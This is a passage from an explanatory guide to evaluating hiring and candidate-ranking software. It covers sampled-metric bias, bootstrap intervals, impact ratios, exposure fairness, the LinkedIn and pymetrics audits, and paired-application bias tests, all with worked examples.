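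Missing labels usually become zeros as well. An evaluator can see how much this matters by computing the score twice, counting every unlabelled person first as irrelevant and then as relevant. If nobody had assessed the applicants at ranks 3 and 5, precision at 5 would lie between 0.60 and 1.00. When the range is that wide, the evaluator needs more labels before comparing systems.

### Averaging over vacancies or over people

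An evaluation covers many vacancies, and their results can be combined in more than one way. Suppose the clerk's software also serves a warehouse, where the recruiter reads 50 applications. The warehouse has 30 suitable applicants, and 12 of them are in the first 50 places.

| | Suitable applicants | Number read | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records office | 4 | 3 | 0.75 |
| Warehouse | 30 | 12 | 0.40 |
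| Average over the two vacancies | – | – | 0.58 |
| Average over all suitable applicants | 34 | 15 | 0.44 |

Averaging over vacancies estimates how well the software does for a typical vacancy, which is what a vendor's customers want to know. Averaging over applicants estimates the chance that a suitable person's application gets read. The average over applicants is lower here because most applicants applied for the vacancy where the software did worse. Someone evaluating a job recommender must similarly choose whether to average over searches or people. If they average over searches, a person who searched 40 times counts 40 times as much as one who searched once and gave up.

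*PJB* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the benchmark of 297 job descriptions and 197,674 resumes, averages scores over job descriptions so that those with many relevant resumes do not dominate. Its main model had an average nDCG at 10 of 0.21. That average does not show that for 30% of the job descriptions, none of the top 20 resumes was relevant.

Adding a second model to reorder the results raised the average to 0.23. nDCG rose from 0.19 to 0.38 on job descriptions that require inference, such as whether experience in one industry carries over to another, but fell from 0.24 to 0.23 on those consisting mostly of explicit requirements, such as location and education. The published averages imply that only about 16 of the 297 job descriptions were in the first group, so a few searches could account for much of its gain. An evaluator who reports scores by type of vacancy should give the number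 of vacancies in each type.

### Scoring against a sample of the pool

Scoring every candidate for every test vacancy can take a lot of computing. A common shortcut is to take the person known to be relevant, add a random sample of perhaps 99 others, and see where the software ranks that person among the 100. However, a system that scores better than another on these samples can score worse when all the candidates are ranked.

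Krichene and Rendle demonstrate this with invented systems that each rank 10,000 items in five searches, with one relevant item per search. In hiring terms, think of 10,000 resumes and one suitable person for each vacancy. Two of the systems, A and C, compare as follows:

| | System A | System C |
|---|---|---|
| Rank of the suitable person in the five searches | 100, 100, 100, 100, 100 | 2, 212, 743, 1,548, 5,342 |
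| Average precision, full pool | 0.010 | 0.101 |
| Average precision, 99 sampled negatives | 0.630 | 0.325 |
| Recall at 10, full pool | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| Recall at 10, 99 sampled negatives | 1.00 | 0.57 |

A recruiter who reads ten names would never find a suitable person with system A and would find one in five with system C. The sampled test makes A look nearly twice as good as C on both measures. The cause is that a random sample contains few of the people who compete for the top places. If the suitable person's true rank is r in a pool of n, and the evaluator draws m others, the expected rank in the sample is

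1 + m × (r − 1) ÷ (n − 1)

For rank 100, this gives 1 + 99 × 99 ÷ 9,999, or about 2. System A's useless 100th places therefore become second places, while C's excellent second place can only rise to first.

Repeating the test with new samples does not expose the error, because the results agree closely and are all biased in the same way. The order also depends on the sample size. According to the full version of *On Sampled Metrics for Item Recommendation*, A has higher average precision than C with 200 sampled negatives, but lower with 500. Recall at 10 doesn't settle into the correct order until the sample reaches about 5,000, half of the pool.

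Krichene and Rendle offer a correction, which converts the rank in the sample back into an estimate of the true rank before computing the score:

Estimated rank = 1 + (n − 1) × (sampled rank − 1) ÷ m

The correction changes a sampled rank of 2 to 102, which is about right for system A. But it leaves a sampled rank of 1 at 1, and a candidate whose true rank is 60 has about a 56% chance of coming first against 99 randomly chosen others. The correction is therefore weakest at the top of the list, where recruiters read. Krichene and Rendle found in their experiments that corrected scores identified the better system more often than uncorrected scores, though the results were noisier, and they still advise against sampling where it can be avoided.

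Later tests support that advice. *A Case Study on Sampling Strategies for Evaluating Neural Sequential Item Recommendation* (2021) concludes that a sampled evaluation will probably rank systems in the wrong order, whatever the dataset, sampling method or number of negatives. *Back to All-Entity Ranking* (2026), on predictions in networks that change over time, returns to ranking every possible item for the same reason. Wang and colleagues score all 197,674 resumes in their main test.

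Some models are too slow to rank the full pool. *ConFit v3* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to reorder only the 20 resumes that an earlier system ranked highest for each job. The best version raised recall at 10 from 0.62 to 0.69. This test is harder than one with random negatives because the earlier system ranked all 20 resumes highly. But if the 20 include all the labelled matches, picking ten at random would give a recall of 0.50 on average. Wang and colleagues keep such tests separate from full-pool results, and compare two reordering models only when both start from the same candidates.

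### Telling a difference from noise

Al Awad and Omar report that reordering their results with a second model raised precision at 10 from 0.7896 to 0.7948. That is one more relevant job in every 19 lists of ten. Precision varied far more between searches, with a reported spread of about 0.29, so a different set of searches might have reversed the result.

The usual way to find out is the *bootstrap*, which uses the test vacancies themselves to estimate how much the result would change with other vacancies. *CoHyDE* (2026), a paper on search models, sets out a version for comparing two systems. Applied to hiring, it goes like this:

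1. Run both systems on the same vacancies. For each vacancy, subtract the old system's score from the new one's.
2. Draw vacancies at random from the test set until the new set is as large as the original. Put each one back after drawing it, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
3. Average the differences in the new set.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and sort the averages. The values 2.5% and 97.5% of the way up the sorted list are the ends of a 95% confidence interval.

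To compute the interval around a single system's score, the evaluator resamples the scores instead of the differences. Jouanneau and colleagues did this with 1,000 resamples of their 200 project descriptions.

Suppose a new version of the clerk's software raises nDCG by 0.1 on 30 vacancies out of 100, lowers it by 0.1 on 20, and leaves it unchanged on the other 50. The average gain is 0.010, and the bootstrap interval runs from about −0.004 to +0.024. Because the interval includes zero, the evaluator cannot rule out that the new version is no better or slightly worse. Halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many vacancies. With 400 vacancies in the same proportions, the interval would run from about +0.003 to +0.017, and the evaluator could be fairly confident of a small improvement.

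Subtracting vacancy by vacancy gives a much narrower interval, because some vacancies are hard for any software. If each system's scores vary between vacancies with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the evaluator treats the two sets of 100 scores as unrelated, the interval for the same gain is about −0.07 to +0.09.

Gains that look meaningful in a table are often uncertain. *OBLIQ-IR* (2026) tested a search model on queries only indirectly related to the documents the model should find. One part of the training method raised nDCG at 10 by 0.024 on 151 mathematics queries, but the interval, −0.003 to +0.050, includes zero. On 254 queries about the US Congress, the gain was 0.085, with an interval from +0.049 to +0.121, which is clearly above zero.

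The method assumes that the vacancies are independent, and *Likert or Not* (2025) states the same assumption for search queries. In hiring it is often false. If one supermarket chain posts 60 nearly identical advertisements, they carry much less information than 60 unrelated vacancies, and the interval will be too narrow. Drawing all of an employer's vacancies together, instead of one vacancy at a time, corrects this. *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get* makes a comparable adjustment in its field experiments by grouping each job seeker's observations when calculating uncertainty.

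Small test sets can also make confidence intervals unreliable. A 95% interval should contain the true value in 95% of repeated tests. *Reliable Confidence Intervals for Information Retrieval Evaluation Using Generative A.I* (2024) found that bootstrap intervals needed at least 40 labelled queries to achieve this on one dataset, and did not quite achieve it with 100 on another. Two methods that add language-model judgments to the human labels needed only about 30 human-labelled queries.

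When the outcome for each vacancy is yes or no, such as whether the first five places contained anyone suitable, *MuninAI* supplements the bootstrap with the *Wilson interval*, a formula designed for proportions. Nine successes in ten vacancies give a Wilson interval from about 60% to 98%, which is too wide to justify advertising a 90% success rate.

When researchers test many versions of a system, the best one will owe part of its lead to luck. Al Awad and Omar compared twelve combinations of settings, so the final score of the best one should come from vacancies not used in that comparison. It also helps to decide in advance how large a gain would be worth having. With enough vacancies, even one extra relevant job in 19 lists would be statistically distinguishable from zero, but an employer might reasonably not care about so small a gain.

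A confidence interval measures only how much the score could vary with the choice of test vacancies. If the labels wrongly exclude a kind of candidate, all 10,000 resamples contain the same error, so the interval does not reflect it.

### What a high score supports

Published scores on this scale are hard to compare. These are the best nDCG at 10 results from four tests:

| Test | What the system ranked | Source of the labels | nDCG at 10 |
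|---|---|---|---|
| Al Awad and Omar | 31,262 job postings | Shared job titles and other fields | 0.95 |
| Jouanneau and colleagues | 4,019 freelancer profiles | Language-model grades for every pair | 0.72 |
| Yu and colleagues, *ConFit v3* | 20 resumes chosen by an earlier system | Recorded acceptances and rejections | 0.61 |
| Wang and colleagues | 197,674 resumes | Language-model judgments of selected pairs | 0.23 |

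The lowest score may well come from the hardest task. A random order would score close to zero on Wang and colleagues' pool, where about eight of nearly 200,000 resumes have a positive label. It would average 0.38 on nDCG at 5 for the clerk's twelve applicants, a third of whom are relevant. A score is easier to interpret next to the scores of a random order and a simple keyword search on the same data.

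A high score is evidence that the system reproduces the labels near the top of the list for vacancies like those in the test. Whether it is also evidence that those people could do the job depends on how the labels were made. For example, correcting the label of one applicant who is qualified with accommodation would change the clerk's scores even if the ranking stayed the same.

Some of the gap between a system's score and a perfect score is also outside the software's control. Yu and colleagues examined ConFit v2's mistakes and judged that 43% had causes no one could identify from the resume and job description. In another 33%, the candidate met every stated requirement but was less competent than other applicants.

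Missing labels can also lower a score. ConFit v3 inspected difficult training examples and found that many contained resumes that looked stronger than the one the employer had accepted. These resumes had no positive label, probably because the candidates had never applied. Removing the difficult examples from training raised nDCG at 10 from 0.55 to 0.58.

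## Comparing groups by selection rate and place in the ranking

Precision, recall and nDCG don't depend on which groups the relevant applicants belong to. If the clerk's software put three good applicants in the first five places of every list, its precision would be 0.60 whether those three were always men or a mixture of men and women. To find out whether a system works equally well for different groups, an evaluator has to know each applicant's group and compare the results between groups.

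### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

The simplest comparison uses pass/fail output, such as whether the software sent an application on to the recruiter. A group's *selection rate* is the share of its applicants whom the system recommends or passes on. Its *impact ratio* compares that rate with the highest one:

Impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

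Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the software advances 60 of the men and 45 of the women. The impact ratio for women is 0.45 ÷ 0.60 = 0.75. Under the *four-fifths rule*, from US federal guidelines of 1978, a ratio below 0.80 is a sign of *adverse impact*, meaning a substantial disadvantage to one group. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) points out that such evidence can be enough to start an investigation but does not necessarily mean that the employer broke the law.

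A ratio based on few people may be low by chance. The usual check is the *two-proportion z-test*:

z = (s₁ − s₂) ÷ √[p × (1 − p) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate of both groups combined. If both groups had the same underlying chance of selection, z would fall between −1.96 and 1.96 about 95% of the time. Bommasani and colleagues count a disparity as adverse impact only if the ratio is below 0.80 and z is at least 1.96.

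| Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio | z | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 of 100 | 45 of 100 | 0.75 | 2.12 | Large, and unlikely to be chance |
| 12 of 20 | 9 of 20 | 0.75 | 0.95 | Large, but could easily be chance |
| 6,000 of 10,000 | 5,500 of 10,000 | 0.92 | 7.15 | Smaller, but almost certainly not chance |

The second row does not show that the groups had equal chances. If the software selected 12 of 20 men and only 6 of 20 women, the ratio would be 0.50 and z would still be just under 1.96. A single vacancy often has too few disabled applicants for this test to be useful.

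The ratio can also mislead when selection rates are very high or very low. If a filter passes 98% of men and 80% of women, the ratio is 0.82, which satisfies the four-fifths rule, yet the filter rejects women at ten times the rate of men. If a system selects 2% of men and 1.5% of women, the ratio is 0.75, which fails the rule, although the rates differ by only one applicant in 200. An evaluator should therefore publish the selection rates and the numbers of applicants next to the ratio.

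A system with several stages needs an impact ratio for the whole process as well as for each stage. If women have an impact ratio of 0.85 at retrieval, at the filters and at the ranking, each stage is above 0.80, but the combined ratio is 0.85³, or about 0.61.

### One vendor and 1,746 positions

Bommasani and colleagues applied the test to recommendations made by pymetrics, a company whose software screens applicants with online games that measure traits such as processing speed, planning ability and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees in the role from that of random people in its database. The model scored each applicant between 0 and 1, and those who scored above 0.5 were recommended. The data cover 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December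 2018 to December 2022.

The first two columns of figures below pool all the positions, while the last three treat each position separately.

| Group | Pooled selection rate | Ratio of pooled rates | Positions tested | Adverse impact, uncorrected | Adverse impact, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 877 | 1.9% | 0.5% |
| Hispanic or Latino | 56.8% | 0.97 | 748 | 6.1% | 0.8% |
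| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 883 | 8.5% | 5.3% |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 772 | 17.6% | 10.6% |

Every pooled ratio is well above 0.80. The paper also gives a lower overall figure for Black applicants, 0.84, apparently because it averages across positions, but this also satisfies the rule. An earlier analysis by pymetrics researchers, which also pooled the applications, had found nothing that would prompt scrutiny. However, Bommasani and colleagues could test 772 positions for adverse impact against Black applicants, and they found it in 82.

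The last column corrects for the number of tests, because hundreds of tests will produce some positive results by chance. Bommasani and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg method. They sorted the 772 tests from smallest to largest *p-value*, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the groups had equal chances. They compared the first p-value with 0.05 ÷ 772, the second with 2 × 0.05 ÷ 772, and so on, and accepted every result up to the last one that fell below its limit. On average, no more than about 5% of the accepted results should be false alarms. The correction reduced the number of positions with adverse impact against Black applicants from 136 to 82.

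Those 82 positions were popular and received 26% of all applications from Black applicants. If Black applicants had been recommended for them at the same rate as the most selected group, another 11,513 applications would have gone forward. The equivalent shortfall for Asian applicants was 29,320. These disparities arose even though the games contain no overt demographic information and pymetrics tries to remove bias from each model. The true numbers may be higher because 62% of applicants did not report belonging to any of the four groups, and the tests left out positions with fewer than 30 applicants who reported their race.

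### How pooling hides a disparity

A small example shows how positions with poor ratios can produce a good pooled ratio. Suppose the same vendor screens applicants for a records office and a warehouse:

| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records office | 60 of 100 | 45 of 100 | 0.75 for women |
| Warehouse | 45 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.75 for men |
| Pooled | 105 of 200 | 105 of 200 | 1.00 |

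The warehouse's preference for women does not help a woman who wanted the office job. Bommasani and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which software recommends only men as doctors and only women as nurses. They argue that the federal guidelines apply to each job anyway, because the guidelines were meant to identify discrimination by a single employer.

Pooling positions can also create a disparity that doesn't exist within any single position. Suppose the software selects 20% of applicants of each sex for the office and 80% for the warehouse. If 80 of 100 women apply to the office, 80 of 100 men apply to the warehouse, and the rest apply to the other workplace, the pooled selection rates are 32% for women and 68% for men, a ratio of 0.47. The gap comes entirely from where men and women applied.

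When positions are too small to test separately, an evaluator can calculate how many women would have been selected for each position at that position's overall rate, then add up the differences from the actual numbers. This removes the false disparity in the second example, where the expected and actual totals are both 32. It doesn't solve the first problem, because a shortfall at the office can still cancel out an excess at the warehouse.

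### People rejected everywhere

Even if every position has a fair impact ratio, the same people may be rejected each time. In the pymetrics data, 10% of people who applied to four positions were recommended for none of them. If each position had rejected applicants independently at the average rate of 42%, the figure would have been about 3%. Bommasani and colleagues calculated the expected figure more exactly, using each position's own rejection rate, and found that more people were rejected everywhere than expected, regardless of how many applications they had made.

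Of the 522 people in the data who applied to exactly ten positions, 4% (about 21 people) were rejected by all ten. The figure for four applications is based on a much larger group of nearly 36,000 people.

The likely cause is that pymetrics kept each person's game results for 330 days and reused them for later applications. Models that give similar weight to the same results will reject the same people. In 42 cases, positions at different companies shared one model, so a rejection by one company guaranteed a rejection by the other. For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues analysed an earlier experiment that sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. The number of applicants rejected everywhere was close to what would be expected if the companies had decided independently. The comparison is only approximate because the experiment measured callbacks for entry-level jobs.

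Bommasani and colleagues also had pymetrics run 939 applicants through 495 models. Every applicant received at least 52 recommendations, so no one was rejected by all the models. But someone applying to jobs related to their earlier applications would need to apply to about 25 to bring the risk of being rejected by all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent. The data do not measure how well anyone would have done the work, so they cannot show whether people rejected from every job they applied for were good candidates.

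### New York City's bias audit

The best-known legal requirement to publish impact ratios is New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021, which the New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) calls a first in the nation. Before using an "automated employment decision tool", an employer must have an independent auditor's results from the past year and publish a summary of them. Under the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), the auditor computes impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for each combination of the two. The employer must publish these ratios, but the rule sets no minimum value for them.

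Comparing combinations of sex and race or ethnicity can reveal disparities that the separate comparisons miss. In one of the department's examples, the lowest ratio is 0.98 by sex and 0.84 by race or ethnicity, but 0.79 for Native American women. That last ratio could easily change because the group is small. The software selected 7 of the 17 women, and selecting one more would have raised the ratio to 0.90. An auditor may leave a category out of the ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data, as long as the summary gives the reason, the number of applicants in the category and their selection rate.

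For software that gives scores without a pass mark, the rule replaces the selection rate with a *scoring rate*, the share of a group's members who score above the median of the whole sample. The scoring rate is simple to compute but may have little to do with whom the recruiter sees. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, but the 20 highest scorers are 16 men and 4 women. The ratio of scoring rates is 1.00, but for a recruiter who reads only the top 20 applications, the ratio of selection rates is 0.25.

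Eightfold AI, which sells hiring software, published audit results for a model that rates candidates from 0 to 5 stars in half-star steps (*Our bias audit results, published in full*, 2026). Eightfold ran the tests, and an independent firm, BABL AI, audited them. The lowest impact ratio was 0.96 by gender, 0.94 by race or ethnicity, and 0.88 for any combination of the two, all above 0.80.

These ratios come from millions of records, so sampling error is negligible, but they still call for caution. The gender comparison excludes 75.0 million records with no known gender, about 76% of the total, and the race comparison excludes 85.6 million, about 85%. People who declared their gender or race may differ from those who did not. Every group's scoring rate was also over 60%, although at most half of a sample can score above its own median. Eightfold explains that it counted candidates at or above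 the median of the full population. Many candidates tie because scores are given in half-star steps, and counting ties as successes tends to bring the ratios closer to 1.

The results may also not apply to a particular employer. According to BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2025), which covers the previous year's audit of the same model, customers can calibrate the job requirements, but the test used no specific calibration. If the records office had made telephone experience a requirement, the audit would not have measured its effect. The rule lets auditors combine data from several employers, as its worked example does. Bommasani and colleagues criticize that example because it appears to merge different positions and employers into one calculation.

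The city does not require auditors to test for differences by disability or age. BABL AI lists both as outside the scope of its audit, along with religion, national origin, pregnancy, sexual orientation and veteran status. Perfect ratios would therefore provide no evidence about how the software treats a deaf applicant. Employers must tell candidates how to request a reasonable accommodation or an alternative process if another law provides for one, but the rule itself does not require them to offer an alternative process.

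The law's definitions also leave out some matching systems. The rule defines a candidate as someone who has applied for a specific position, so a recruiter's search among people who have not applied appears to fall outside it. The law also covers software only if it is the only factor in the decision, outweighs every other criterion, or overrides other conclusions. Bommasani and colleagues cite research which found that the law has had less effect because employers have discretion to decide whether it covers them.

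### Exposure in a ranked list

Selection rates count everyone in the top k equally, but a recruiter may read the first few names much more carefully than the rest. *Exposure* is the attention a candidate can expect at a given rank. Evaluators often model it with nDCG's discount, so that first place counts as 1, second as 0.63 and tenth as 0.29. If a shortlist has three men in the first three places and three women in the next three, average exposure is 0.71 for the men and 0.39 for the women. On average, the women can expect 55% as much attention as the men, even though all six made the shortlist.

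Singh, Kash and Ohannessian (2026), in *Scoring Is Not Enough*, use a measure that also takes relevance into account:

Gap = | (sum of exposure × relevance in group A) ÷ size of A − (sum of exposure × relevance in group B) ÷ size of B |

Without the relevance terms, the formula compares only average exposure. Dividing each group's exposure by its total relevance, instead of its size, compares the attention the group receives with its merit. This second version follows the principle of *exposure in proportion to merit*, which Behzad, Devic and colleagues (2025), in *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search*, trace to a 2018 proposal by A. Singh and T. Joachims.

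The argument for proportional exposure is clearest when candidates are nearly equal. Suppose the software estimates the merit of two clerks at 0.80 and 0.79. If it always ranks them in that order, the second clerk gets 37% less exposure because of a 1% difference in merit. No single list can divide exposure in proportion to merit, but the software could alternate the order over many searches, ranking the first clerk on top about 51% of the time.

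Singh and colleagues follow the convention that the gap is zero if one group is absent from the list, so software that removed every woman at the retrieval stage would get a perfect score. Measures that divide by a group's total relevance are undefined when nobody in that group has a positive label. Rampisela (2025), in *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems*, notes that such division by zero is one of several known problems, and that for many measures nobody has established which outputs would receive the fairest or least fair score.

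Singh and colleagues prove that sorting people by score cannot always reach the best compromise between a useful list and a small gap. In their counterexample, everyone within a group is equally relevant, so a fixed score must put one whole group ahead of the other in every search. But the best order depends on how many people from each group are in the list. A second step that rearranges the list after scoring can account for those numbers.

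### LinkedIn's re-ranking rule

LinkedIn's researchers described such a step in 2019. According to Behzad and colleagues, it uses each group's share of the candidates retrieved for a search, p, and tries to satisfy this condition at every rank k:

p × k, rounded down ≤ group members in the first k places ≤ p × k, rounded up

If 40% of the retrieved candidates are women, the first three places must include one or two women, the first five exactly two, and the first ten exactly four. Behzad and colleagues write that the software fills each place with the highest-scoring person from whichever group is most underrepresented so far.

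LinkedIn measured the effect with *skew at k*, the natural logarithm of a group's share of the top k divided by its target share. If the target for women is 40% and the top ten includes three women, their skew is ln(0.30 ÷ 0.40), or about −0.29. The men's skew is ln(0.70 ÷ 0.60), or about +0.15. *MinSkew* is the lowest skew for any group, here −0.29. A MinSkew of zero means every group has exactly its target share.

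LinkedIn reported that re-ranking improved average MinSkew in the first 100 places from −0.259 to −0.011, which means the worst-represented group went from about 77% of its target share to about 99%. But the target is the group's share of the retrieved candidates, so re-ranking cannot correct under-representation that arises in retrieval. If women make up half of the qualified people on LinkedIn but 40% of those retrieved, a MinSkew of zero still leaves them with 40% of the first 100 places.

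### An independent audit of LinkedIn

Behzad and colleagues tested LinkedIn's search without the company's permission or knowledge, using Recruiter Lite, a cheaper version of its recruiting product. Between December 2024 and May 2025, they collected rankings of about 26,000 candidates from 78 searches. Some searches used a plain job title, such as "civil engineer", and were limited to the New York area. For the others, a language model turned real job advertisements into detailed searches, which the researchers narrowed until they could see nearly all the results. They repeated many of the searches over five days.

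LinkedIn does not show recruiters a candidate's gender or race, so Behzad and colleagues inferred both from names. The gender labels agreed with manual labels for 95% of 5,700 profiles. For race, agreement averaged only 72%, even after the researchers reduced the categories to non-Hispanic white and everyone else, so the results for gender are more reliable.

In nearly all the detailed searches, women had less than their share of the first 25 places. The imbalance shrank further down the ranking and had mostly disappeared by about the 75th place. Across both kinds of search, the estimated average MinSkew was −0.36 for the first 25 places and −0.21 for the first 100, both clearly below the −0.011 that LinkedIn had reported.

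That comparison overstates the problem, because even a random order has a negative MinSkew. In a short list the shares can't match exactly, and the logarithm penalizes shortfalls more heavily than it rewards excesses: half the target share gives −0.69, while one and a half times the target gives only +0.41. Random orders, which Behzad and colleagues also computed, make a better baseline. These are the average skews:

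| | Women, first 25 | Men, first 25 | Women, first 100 | Men, first 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job-title searches | −0.253 | +0.012 | −0.104 | −0.046 |
| Detailed searches | −0.144 | +0.040 | −0.090 | +0.002 |
| Random order | −0.105 | −0.064 | −0.072 | −0.037 |

In the first 25 places, women's skew was 0.27 below men's in the job-title searches and 0.18 below in the detailed ones, compared with 0.04 in a random order. This supports the finding that women were underrepresented near the top, although results varied widely between searches. In the first 100 places, women's own skew was only slightly worse than in a random order.

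Behzad and colleagues conclude that LinkedIn probably still applies some correction for gender, since the imbalance fades further down the list. This is weak evidence because a group's share of the top k must approach its share of the whole list as k approaches the length of the list, and six of the eight searches with the most complete results returned fewer than 200 people. The audit also doesn't establish whether the men near the top were better qualified, because it compared women's positions in the ranking with their share of the results and had no relevance labels.

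Behzad and colleagues used the five-day data to measure *churn*, the share of a group's members in the top k on one day who are no longer there on a later day. In the job-title searches, 81% of the women in the first 25 places had left them four days later, compared with 73% of the men. In a statistical model that allowed for the passing days, women's churn was 7 percentage points higher than men's in the first 25 places and 4 points higher in the first 50, but no different in the first 75 or 100. Churn did not differ significantly by race.

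Some churn is useful, because a recruiter who repeats a search wants to see new people. A woman who leaves the first 25 may be replaced by another woman, so higher churn does not necessarily reduce women's total exposure. But it gives each woman less time to be noticed before she drops down the list. The researchers could not tell whether people disappeared because the software had reshuffled the list or because someone had hired them.

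### When the group measures conflict

An evaluator might want equal selection rates, equal recall among qualified people, and exposure in proportion to merit. One ranking often cannot provide all three. Suppose ten people from group A and ten from group B apply for a job. The relevance labels mark six people in A and three in B as qualified, all equally so, and the recruiter reads six applications. Group B has a third of the qualified people, so exposure in proportion to merit would give it a third of the attention.

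| First six places | Selection rates, A and B | Recall, A and B | B's share of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A B A B A B | 30% and 30% | 50% and 100% | 43% |
| A A A A B B | 40% and 20% | 67% and 67% | 22% |
| B A A A A A | 50% and 10% | 83% and 33% | 30% |

Everyone in these lists is qualified, so precision at 6 is 1.00 for all three. The first list equalizes selection rates, the second equalizes recall, and the third comes close to proportional exposure, but each does badly on the other two measures.

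Better ordering can resolve part of the conflict. Moving the two B candidates in the second list to places 2 and 4 keeps recall equal and gives B 32% of the exposure. No ordering can reconcile equal recall with equal selection rates here, because when the software selects only qualified people:

Selection rate = share of the group who are qualified × recall

The labels mark 60% of group A and 30% of group B as qualified. Equal recall therefore produces an impact ratio of 0.30 ÷ 0.60 = 0.50, well below four-fifths. The software could equalize both recall and selection rates only by selecting some unqualified people from group B, which would lower precision.

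Selection rates are useful because they can be calculated without relevance labels. In *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring*, Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues (2025) warn that hiring data contain measurement errors that affect some groups more than others, especially in the outcomes that software learns to predict. An impact ratio can reveal a disparity even when the labels contain the same bias as the software. However, an employer can improve the ratio by advancing candidates who cannot do the job, which helps neither the candidates nor the employer.

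Equal recall is closer to what most applicants would consider fair, since a qualified person has the same chance of being read whichever group they belong to. But it depends on the labels being right. Suppose three more people in B are qualified with accommodation, but the labels mark them as unqualified. The second list then reaches only two of B's six qualified people, so its real recall is 67% for A and 33% for B. The first list, which had looked unfair to A, has a real recall of 50% for both groups.

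Exposure is the most informative of the three measures when recruiters contact only the first few people they see, because the other two treat first and sixth place alike. However, it relies on a model of how recruiters read the list. A group's exposure can also look good when one person gets most of the attention, as in the third list, where one candidate has an excellent chance of a call but two equally qualified people from the same group go unread.

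## Testing with paired applications

The audit of LinkedIn could not determine whether the men ranked near the top were better qualified, because the men and women in the lists differed in many ways. A *paired application* test avoids this problem. The evaluator prepares two applications that are identical except for one signal, such as gender or disability, and checks whether the software ranks them differently.

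Economists developed the method to study employers. *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening* (Glazko, Mohammed and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2004 experiment in which résumés with names such as Emily or Greg got 50% more callbacks than résumés with names such as Lakisha or Jamal. Such experiments usually show the two versions to different people, because someone who saw both might notice the trick. Software can score both versions for the same vacancy, so the evaluator can see how the name or other signal affects each applicant's rank.

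### Running the test

1. Choose the base profiles. Real ones are more varied, but synthetic ones expose nobody's data. Include people who suit the job and people who don't.
2. Write a second version that changes one signal. If one version lists membership of an association for deaf people, the other should list a comparable membership, such as a hiking club, so that both have the same number of lines.
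3. Ask a person to check that nothing else has changed, and check that the software can detect the signal.
4. Score the competing candidates once, and keep those scores fixed.
5. Rank each version separately among the same competitors, never both in one list.
6. Score some identical copies as well, to see how much the results vary by chance.
7. Measure how often both versions reach the top k, how far the rank moves, and in which direction.

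The test includes unsuitable people because software can also discriminate by promoting everyone who carries a certain signal. Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, point out that a test limited to qualified candidates would miss this. Their method, developed at ManpowerGroup, uses language models to write the base résumés and then insert the signals.

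It also shows why a person should do the check in step 3. Yashwant and colleagues propose comparing the two versions' match scores to find out whether the inserted text changed a candidate's apparent qualifications. But a biased system would also give the versions different scores, so this comparison can't distinguish a badly written pair from discrimination.

A signal can also go unnoticed. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (*Before a Human Reads the Name*, 2026) asked four language models to identify the group that each of 504 résumé versions was meant to suggest. The models recognized the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions at least 98.5% of the time. They recognized the White versions only 8% of the time, mostly because the models answered that they could not tell.

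### Overlap, size and direction

The formulas below come from Jouanneau and colleagues, who built the Malt benchmark. For the deaf-association example, they become:

Rank of a version = 1 + number of competitors with a higher score

Shift = rank of the hiking-club version − rank of the deaf-association version

Overlap at k = pairs with both versions in the top k ÷ pairs with at least one version in the top k

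A positive shift means the deaf-association version did better. Suppose the evaluator tests six applicants for the clerk's job, and the recruiter reads ten applications.

| Applicant | Rank with hiking club | Rank with deaf association | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| C | 8 | 14 | −6 |
| D | 12 | 9 | +3 |
| E | 40 | 52 | −12 |
| F | 150 | 130 | +20 |

Four applicants reach the top ten in at least one version, but only A and B do so in both, so overlap at 10 is 2 ÷ 4 = 0.50. The *mean absolute shift*, calculated without the signs, is 42 ÷ 6 = 7 places. Nearly half of the 42 places come from F, whom the recruiter wouldn't reach in either version.

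The *rank-biserial correlation* measures direction. The evaluator drops the zero shifts and numbers the rest from smallest to largest, ignoring the signs. Here A gets 1, D gets 2, C gets 3, E gets 4 and F gets 5. Then:

Direction = (sum for positive shifts − sum for negative shifts) ÷ (sum for all shifts)

The direction score is (7 − 8) ÷ 15 = −0.07, on a scale from −1 to 1. The software shows almost no consistent preference, but C's application is read only if it omits the association, and D's only if it mentions it. The score also ignores the size of the shifts, so it would be −1 if every applicant moved down by a single place.

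Holding the competitors fixed matters because a signal may affect every application that contains it. Yashwant and colleagues instead ranked each version only against other candidates with the same inserted signals. If software deducted ten points from every applicant who mentioned a disability, their ranks in such a test would not change, and the penalty would show only in their scores.

Their trial also shows how a summary figure can make a change look small. They ranked 100 candidates for each of five jobs and counted the share who entered or left the top ten. The highest figure was 3.2%, below their limit of 5%. But that figure counts both entrants and leavers as a share of all 100 candidates, so it means that 16% of those in the top ten lost their places. The trial provides little evidence about disability in particular, because every version that mentioned a disability also changed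 at least one other signal, such as age, languages or distance from work.

### The Malt benchmark

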